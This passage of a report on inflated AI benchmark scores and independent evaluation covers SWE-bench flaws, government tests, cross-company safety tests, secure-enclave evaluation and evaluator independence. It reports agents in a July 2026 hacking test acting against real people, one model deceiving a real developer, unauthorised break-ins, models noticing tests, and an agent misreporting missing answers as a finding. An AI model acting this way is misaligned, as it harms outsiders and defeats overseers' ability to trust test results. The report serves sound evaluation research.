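CoDeC, the third, shows the model another question from the same benchmark and checks whether that makes the suspect question more predictable. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, but a model already familiar with the benchmark gains little or gets worse. CoDeC reported exposure in all 32 cases and was therefore right in half of them. It seems to detect familiarity with this kind of text, without showing whether the model has seen these particular questions. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it only to compare models, and conclude that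 a developer's records of its training data are still the best evidence.

The most successful detector thus requires an unseen reference set from the same source as the public questions. A private half of the test set meets this requirement, but anyone who has one can also simply compare a model's scores on the public and private halves.

### Separating exposure from the collection procedure

A private half can detect exposure to the public questions, but as in any random split, both halves come from the same collection procedure. If a model has learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions, perhaps from other work they sold to its developer, it will do equally well on both halves. Equal scores therefore don't show how much the model's performance depends on that procedure.

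To measure that, we also need an independently collected test set, and some older models that can't have seen any of the questions. Suppose a new model and a group of older ones get these scores, in percent:

| | Public half | Private half | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 92 | 88 | 79 |
| Older models, average | 60 | 60 | 55 |

The older models do equally well on both halves, so the public questions are no easier than the private ones. The new model's extra 4 points on the public half are due to exposure to those questions.

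The remaining gap is the 9 points between the new model's scores on the private half and the independent set. The older models score 5 points lower on the independent set, which suggests that its questions are harder. If the harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, difficulty explains 5 of the 9 points and leaves 4 unexplained.

But a harder test usually costs a strong model fewer points than an average one, as on CIFAR-10. We can allow for this by using odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

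1. The older models' odds fall from 60/40 = 1.50 to 55/45 = 1.22, so the independent set multiplies their odds by 0.815.
2. The new model's odds on the private half are 88/12 = 7.33. Multiplying by 0.815 gives 5.98.
3. Odds of 5.98 correspond to a score of 85.7%.

Difficulty now explains only 2.3 points and leaves 6.7. (This is the same as saying that shifts in difficulty add up in log-odds. On the probit scale from the image experiments, difficulty explains 2.7 points and leaves 6.3.)

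We can't tell which calculation is right from the older models' average, but we might be able to from their individual scores. If the older models that scored 75% lost as many points as those that scored 50%, we should subtract points. If they lost fewer, in the proportion that the odds predict, we should use odds. Either result would still be uncertain for a model that scores 88%, because none of the older models scored that high.

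The remaining 4 to 6.7 points are the best estimate of how much the new model benefits from the original collection procedure. It may have learned shortcuts, or conventions about what counts as a right answer, from training data that resembles the benchmark. Another possibility is that the older models failed the hardest questions in both sets, so their scores would not show a difference that affects only strong models. The estimate also depends on everyone having run and graded the models in the same way on all three sets.

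The comparison needs many questions. With 500 in each set, the margin of error is about 3.7 points for the exposure estimate and up to 7.6 points for the remainder, so neither result would be clear. With 5,000 in each set, the margins shrink to about 1.2 and 2.4 points.

Suitable older models are also hard to keep available. Haimes and colleagues note that companies withdraw old models because maintaining them costs money, and that the remaining ones become less and less comparable to new ones. Patel and colleagues eased part of this problem for GIM by testing 22 recent models on both halves before publishing anything, so those scores will remain after the models are withdrawn. But nobody will be able to run a withdrawn model on an independent set written later, so the older models' third score has to come from a set that exists while they are still available.

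## Developers' scores and outside measurements of frontier models

Outside evaluations of a released model differ in how much they change from the developer's own. Some change very little, such as who runs the test, and leave most causes of inflated scores in place. Others change almost everything, including what counts as good work, which can expose more of those causes but also introduces differences in difficulty and grading.

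### The same questions with another runner

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond with the scores developers had reported. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The comparison used the best model Epoch had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score, % | Epoch's score, % | Difference, points |
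|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed. All the differences are under 3 points, and Epoch found none statistically significant. Excluding Mistral, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average.

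The significance test is weak. Epoch's standard errors run from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated a score by 4 to 6 points and still passed. The standard errors are also too large for this comparison, because they seem to include chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. As with the MNIST digits, that variation cancels out when both sides use the same items, so a difference like Llama 4 Maverick's may be real. The small size of the differences is more reassuring than the test result.

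The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reproduced the developer's GPQA score for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). This kind of agreement rules out invented scores and large advantages from test settings, such as asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

As with any rerun of a public benchmark, it leaves exposure, repeated use of the test and shortcuts open. (Exposure needn't have much effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear evidence that it had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.)

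### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code to address it. Hidden tests check that the change works and doesn't break the rest of the program. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, and the 500 it kept because they looked sound became SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model.

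OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that models may have seen the problems in training, since the projects are public and many developers train on public code. To test this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could recite details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini reproduced one solution when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had the official solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

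Second, many of the hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required code details that were not in the description, in one case the name of a particular function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

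OpenAI audited only problems that a model had failed, which are more likely to be impossible, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it did not audit.

Exposure to the problems can raise a model's score, and tests that reject correct work can lower it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If exposure explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. But if those 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, the tests may have rejected correct work on the other 51, lowering the score by up to 10.2 points. Exposure may also have helped on sound problems, which nobody has counted. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.2's score overstates or understates its ability to fix software.

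### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from other codebases. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set of 1,865 tasks divided into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Codebases | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI |
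| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private code | Scale AI and its partners |

The held-out part comes from different projects than the public part, so it is closer to a test that holds out a whole source than to a random split. A lower score on it could mean that a model was exposed to the public part, or just that the held-out projects are harder. The choice of held-out tasks is secret, but the code behind them is on the web. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, relies on the open-source projects' strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, to protect the test. These licences may discourage companies from training on the code, but only the commercial code is inaccessible to them.

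When Scale AI launched the benchmark in September 2025, it published results for the public and commercial parts. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The margin of error on each gap is about 5 points, so GPT-5's gap of about 8 points is probably not due to chance alone, but Opus 4.1's gap of about 5 points may be. The gaps could reflect exposure to the public material during training, or start-ups' private code may be harder to work on than a well-known, well-documented open-source project.

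More recent figures are difficult to compare at all. In June 2026, Wombatech (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, listed three "best" scores:

- 80.3% on the public part, for Claude Fable 5 as run by Anthropic
- 59.1% on the public part, for GPT-5.4 as run by Scale AI
- 47.1% on the commercial part, for Claude Opus 4.6 as run by Scale AI

These are three different models. Anthropic also used its own scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files), whereas Scale AI runs models in a standard set-up. The 21-point gap between the first two scores therefore reflects both a better model and a different set-up, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed. According to Morph (2026), Scale AI's public leaderboard still had no entry for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3 by mid-September. Any SWE-bench Pro scores for the newest models come only from their developers.

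Scores on SWE-bench Verified also depend on how evaluators run the test. CAISI notes that its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suspects that the difference comes from its instructions, its scaffold and its limit on how much text the model can process. Developers' scores for coding agents are harder to reproduce than their scores on multiple-choice questions.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and one by engineers found 249. The Decoder cites a task whose description called for one space but whose hidden test expected two.

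The best models pass some of the broken tasks anyway. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only 531 sound, and the engineers' found 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents considered broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some are easy to pass because their tests check too little, about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. In the other tasks, at least 26 or 36 respectively, the model met a requirement that was missing from the description or did the right thing despite a misleading description. It may have inferred what the maintainers wanted from the surrounding code. It may also have seen the solution, although in February OpenAI had found far less leakage from SWE-bench Pro than from Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution.

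### Why the drop from Verified to Pro is not inflation

In summer 2025 the best models solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified and 23% of SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder, with longer tasks from larger and more varied codebases, and the two benchmarks also differ in their share of broken tasks. The 52-point gap is therefore not a measure of inflation, which means a difference between comparable tests.

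The previous section's method of separating difficulty from exposure, which uses older models that had seen neither test, doesn't work here. Models old enough to have missed SWE-bench Verified's problems solve almost none of either benchmark. Scale AI did find that the same four models led both. Within eight months, the top score on the new benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, so developers could quickly fix most of what held models back on it, whether by building better coding agents or, less desirably, by training on similar tasks.

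A video game provides a cleaner comparison. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so models' training data includes much advice about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch had models play both the game and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. That setting is easier in the sequel, where top human players win an estimated 95% of runs, compared with 85% in the original.

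We can use the human players to adjust for difficulty. Their odds of winning rise from 85/15 = 5.67 in the original to 95/5 = 19 in the sequel, a factor of 3.35. Astra's odds in the original are 17/83 = 0.205. Multiplying by 3.35 gives 0.687, or a win rate of about 41%. Astra won 35% of its games in the sequel, so knowing more about the original perhaps adds 6 points to its win rate. This figure is rough because the human rates are estimates and people have had years to practise the original. But it suggests that most of Astra's skill carried over to a game it had read much less about.

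### Unpublished government tests beside public ones

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, four of which are shown in the table. Seven had public questions or sources, and DeepSeek could not have downloaded the other two. One of those two was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

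| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |

DeepSeek's model scored 7 points below GPT-5.5 on the public coding test and 34 points below it on the unpublished one. CAISI concludes that the model performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched models that were two months old.

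DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop from 74 on SWE-bench Verified to 44 on PortBench does not appear to be due to an inflated public score, because it matches the pattern in the two American models' scores. GPT-5.4 mini drops by a similar amount, from 73 to 41, while Opus 4.6 drops from 79 to 60. A SWE-bench Verified score of 74 is a sixth of the way from 73 to 79, and a sixth of the way from 41 to 60 is about 44, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score.

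These results show no sign that DeepSeek's model was more exposed to SWE-bench Verified than its American rivals, though all four could have been exposed to about the same degree. The simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates good models from very good ones, since a gap of eight points there corresponds to a gap of 37 on PortBench. This is partly because its flawed tests limit how high a model can score without prior exposure.

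DeepSeek's choice of tests does seem to have made its model look stronger. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which the model was level with the leaders, while CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, which was drawn from an existing training platform, DeepSeek's model was also far behind GPT-5.5, at 32% against 71%. A developer can report every score accurately and still give too favorable an impression of its model by leaving out the subjects in which it is weak.

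### Tasks from the evaluator's own work

Epoch tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without help.

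In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch's staff graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the standards they apply to one another. Both models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that a task at 65% has still failed, because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

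Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Chance is one possible explanation for why two models tie on the index but differ by 17 points on work tasks. If we assume that the difference between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error with 11 tasks is about 17 points, so the gap would be on the edge of significance.

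The index may also hide differences that matter for Epoch's tasks, which include building data tools but no mathematical proofs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that an earlier pair of models from the same companies scored 166 and 164 overall. OpenAI's model was ahead in mathematics, and Anthropic's was ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164.

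Other evaluators' tests would give different results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because a test drawn from one employer's work is excellent evidence for that employer but fairly weak evidence for anyone else, just as validating a model on one hospital's patients is weaker evidence for other hospitals.

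None of this shows that the index scores are inflated. Training to the test is only one of three reasons Hong and colleagues give for why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. The others are that designers often set benchmarks to track progress between models, with no human standard for comparison, and that they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. The last reason probably matters a lot here, because models did best on Epoch's well-defined tasks and worst on those that required judgment, which are hard to include in a benchmark with automatic grading.

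### Safety tests by a competitor

Comparable pairs of scores are much scarcer for safety. A developer and an outsider would need to test the same version of a model with the same safeguards switched on, agree on what counts as a failure, and each report a failure rate. Developers usually keep their safety prompts private, and outsiders often report examples of failures without saying how common they are.

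In the most direct attempt, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in June and July 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual external safeguards.

Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more likely to help simulated users with harmful projects. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

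An exercise like this could measure how much a developer's own tests favour its own models. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of company i's model on company j's test. Suppose each score is the sum of the model's quality, the test's easiness and a home advantage h that applies only when i and j are the same company. Then

$$(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) - (s_{AB} - s_{BB}) = 2h$$

In an invented example, company A's model scores 90 on A's test and 78 on B's, while B's model scores 80 on A's test and 84 on B's. A's model therefore leads by 10 points on A's test and trails by 6 on B's. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels out the quality of the models and the easiness of the tests, leaving 10 − (−6) = 16 points. This difference counts the home advantage twice, once for each company, so the home advantage is 8 points.

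The home advantage, h, could be negative. A company that tests its own models for months will fix many of the failures it finds, which raises their scores on its tests, but it may also design those tests around the weaknesses it knows best, which lowers them. Nobody can calculate h from the 2025 results, because the tests covered different kinds of conduct and gave no common score. The companies also warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Still, o3 did well on the other company's tests, so the results don't suggest that each company's tests simply favoured its own models.

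### The UK institute's July 2026 test

An outside test of frontier models' hacking ability also led to a serious finding about their conduct. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. The agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off, which AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes as normal for this kind of test. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

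The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, records 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of two challenges. All 19 actions failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the actions occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive the developer of a real software project. In its October assessment of the incident, Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

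A test of hacking skill records whether the agent completed the challenge, so a run would get the same score even if the agent also deceived a stranger. The institute learned of the problem from its network traffic.

Anthropic's own test records contained evidence of similar conduct, although nobody noticed it at the time. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January, six months before the institute's test.

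The two sets of figures can't be used to measure inflation. Ten of 122 runs is 8%, and three of 141,000 transcripts is about 0.002%, so the outside rate is nearly 4,000 times higher. But the institute counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The tasks and models also differed, and some of the models were much older than Mythos 5. An automatic search through 141,000 transcripts will also miss things that people would notice in 122.

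Outside tests had missed it as well. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the institute had earlier given four Claude models, including a preview of Mythos, opportunities to undermine safety research, and none did so unprompted. A model that behaves well as a research assistant may behave differently when its task is to break into a network, so an independent test doesn't help much if it covers the wrong situation.

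The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A developer who had tested for safety only by asking the model about such attacks would have been wrongly reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would have acted if they had believed the situation was real.

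### Safety tests assembled from past failures

Developers' own tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview reports that GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies to 99% of a standard set of prompts that a model should refuse, and to 71% of a harder set that OpenAI had made to measure further progress. The developer, model and measure were the same, so the 28-point difference comes from the choice of prompts. Neither figure measures how often ordinary conversations go well.

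The effect is strongest when the test consists of past failures, as with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. Suppose models A and B each fail on 2,000 of the same 100,000 requests, or 2%, and 1,000 of those requests are ones where both fail. If the developer collects the 2,000 requests that A failed as a test set and runs B on it, B fails on 1,000 of them, or 50%.

That 50% is 25 times B's real failure rate, so the test greatly understates how safe B is. It also makes B look like a big improvement on A, which failed on every item, when the two are equally safe. If B is the next version of A, the developer will see its failure rate halve without having made any progress. (Some of A's failures will have been bad luck, so running A again on the same items would give a rate below 100%. The developer should at least compare B with that second run.)

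Test sets made of known failures are still useful because failures are rare in ordinary traffic. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain only about 40 of B's failures, so a set of known failures gives the developer far more relevant cases for the same cost. If a model repeats an old failure, that failure clearly hasn't been fixed. But the developer can't use the result as a failure rate, which has to be measured on a random sample of traffic.

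The same selection can happen with tests of capability. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test of how well models do Epoch's own work because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so results on the remaining tasks slightly understate how much of that work a model can do.

This will soon matter more for tests of conduct, because developers and outsiders are both building new tests from the summer's incidents. OpenAI has built an alignment test modelled on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The institute's replays start from a scenario that it chose because Mythos 5 had behaved badly in it. Some of the improvement in newer models could therefore come from the choice of scenario, as with A and B. To find out how much, the institute would need to run Mythos 5 and its successors on new scenarios, chosen without knowing how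 any of the models would behave in them.

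## How third-party tests are arranged and what limits their independence

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without telling its developer. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay on the developer's computers. An outside evaluator needs some cooperation from the developer to test a closed model.

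### The path of a secret question

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 secret questions for a closed model. A typical test goes like this:

1. The evaluator's staff, or contractors, write the questions and reference answers.
2. The evaluator sends the questions to the developer's API, the interface through which customers' programs use the model.
3. The developer's servers decrypt each question, usually run safety filters on it, and pass it to the model.
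4. The evaluator receives the answers and grades them, using a script, a person or another language model.
5. The evaluator shares the results with the developer and publishes whatever their agreement allows.

The questions stop being secret at step 3, because the developer can log each one along with the model's answer and the account that sent it. The developer doesn't receive the reference answers, but it could pay experts to write some. If the evaluator uses another company's model for grading at step 4, that company sees the questions and usually the reference answers.

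Developers deal with this by promising not to log the evaluator's questions, often in a contract. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, argue that such promises may not prevent accidents, in which test questions end up in training data without anyone intending it. Even a small risk adds up over many tests. If each test of a new model has a 1% chance of leaving a usable copy of the questions in a developer's records, then after 40 tests the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. (The 1% is invented, and nobody outside the companies is in a position to measure it.)

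A developer that recognizes the evaluator's account name could answer with a different version of the model, or with different safeguards, and the evaluator would have trouble noticing. The evaluator can partly check for this by sending some of the questions again from an ordinary customer's account.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from using the test repeatedly. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published the best score. If all 27 had been equally good, and chance typically moved each rating by 10 points, the best rating would have been about 20 points too high. Because this takes only the scores, not the questions, an evaluator also has to limit how many versions a developer can submit.

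### Hiding the questions and the weights

An evaluator could keep its benchmark secret from the developer by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights for this purpose.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What protects the secrets |
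|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Terms of service |
| API without logging | Evaluator, and developer while the model runs | Developer | The developer's promise |
| Weights handed over | Evaluator | Both | The evaluator's security |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The chips and the software on them |

Google DeepMind tried the last arrangement in a pilot it announced in August 2026. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. A secure enclave is a computing environment whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

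The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign a report on the software it is running. The report contains a hash of each layer of software, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. Before sending anything secret, each party compares these fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to.

That protects both parties from an outsider, but they also need protection from each other. The developer's code processes the evaluator's questions, and a hidden line in it could send them to the developer. Each party therefore reviews the other's code before it runs. If a party wants to keep some lines secret, a program checks that those lines use only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two lists of numbers.

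Trask and colleagues describe the whole procedure roughly as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. This party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the signed report.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and any grading code.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
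5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

The model in the pilot was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025 that fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI's staff judged the responses. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

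The technical report, whose authors include staff of AVERI and the Singapore institute, gives no scores. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, but it doesn't show whether Gemini would have scored differently on prompts that Google had seen. MLCommons also gives developers practice prompts for AILuminate, so a next experiment could run both sets in the enclave and compare the scores.

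### How well the pilot hid the prompts

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. The technical report qualifies this claim. AVERI could not inspect or check all of the code that runs Gemini, because some of it is proprietary and rewriting it with approved functions would have taken too much work. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and both parties relied on a Google service to sign and verify the enclave's attestation report.

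The guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip makers don't collude against the user. But the cloud provider here was Google, the developer AVERI was keeping the prompts from. Google had little to gain from stealing prompts for an old, small model. Still, an evaluator with more valuable secrets would want to run code it can fully inspect on a different company's cloud.

The name "double-blind" is also questionable. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the drug, so their expectations can't affect the results. In the pilot, each side was only kept from seeing the other's property, and AVERI's staff knew whose model they were grading. AVERI could have blinded the graders too by mixing in responses from other models and removing the names.

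OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with public material, running GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The title's claim to be first therefore depends on the word "proprietary".

An enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, and Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the legal agreements and code review. Larger models will need many connected chips, which the pilot didn't use. The method also suits question-and-answer tests better than tests of agents, because an agent that needs the open internet can't work in an environment designed to let nothing out.

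### A benchmark that a developer paid for

The independence of a third-party test can depend on the contract behind it, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous best was about 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

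Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and most of the solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors.

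To allow an independent check, Epoch arranged a holdout of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. If a model does much better on the other 250, it may have trained on their solutions. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points, so the holdout can reveal only a large boost from exposure to the solutions. It also offers weaker protection than a fully private set, since a company with the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

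None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can use them to learn which areas of mathematics to work on without training on them, and OpenAI's competitors did not have the same opportunity. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model, its computing budget and the set of problems had all changed since the earlier result, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure exposure to the problems either.

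### Money, jobs and future access

Evaluators can also depend on developers for income, staff and access to the next model. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* points out that AI companies control access, timing and the terms of non-disclosure agreements, and that their staff and the evaluators' often belong to the same circles. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, for instance, spent seven years at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That experience is useful to an organisation that works on audits, and people without it may not know what to look for. (AVERI doesn't see itself as a regular auditor. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as closer to a think tank that also runs pilot audits.)

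The double-blind pilot had ties of this kind too. Google was a founding member of MLCommons, which supplied AVERI's prompts, and OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the enclave software, thanks Google for early funding. AVERI had also taken part in the working groups that defined what counts as a violation. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't make the results wrong.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, proposed minimum standards in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. The signatories say that frontier AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on what they find. They also ask companies to use several organisations and to let them report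 where they disagree.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed rules. By his account, the employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules require an evaluator to disclose whether a competitor owns part of it, but don't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. They also allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

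Better rules could close most of these gaps, but the prospect of future access, also on Bak-Coleman's list, is the hardest to address. An evaluator that wants to test the next model may soften its report even if nobody has offered it anything, so there is no payment to disclose. A developer could remove much of this incentive by committing in advance to several years of access or by letting someone else choose the evaluators.

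### Evaluators inside the company

Many evaluators now want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is too late for problems that arise during development. Such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

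On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's version of this arrangement will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026) reports doubts about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

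The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a good warning. An evaluator working inside the company may read training records and interview engineers, but if it then runs the company's own test, the score will reflect the same shortcuts as before. Access is more useful if the evaluator uses it to find out how the company collected its data. It could check whether the same vendor wrote the safety test and the training examples, which outsiders currently can't check.

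### The same suppliers under different names

A test can have a separate owner and still come from much the same collection procedure. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- The evaluator and the developer hire the same contractor, who may assign the same writers to both.
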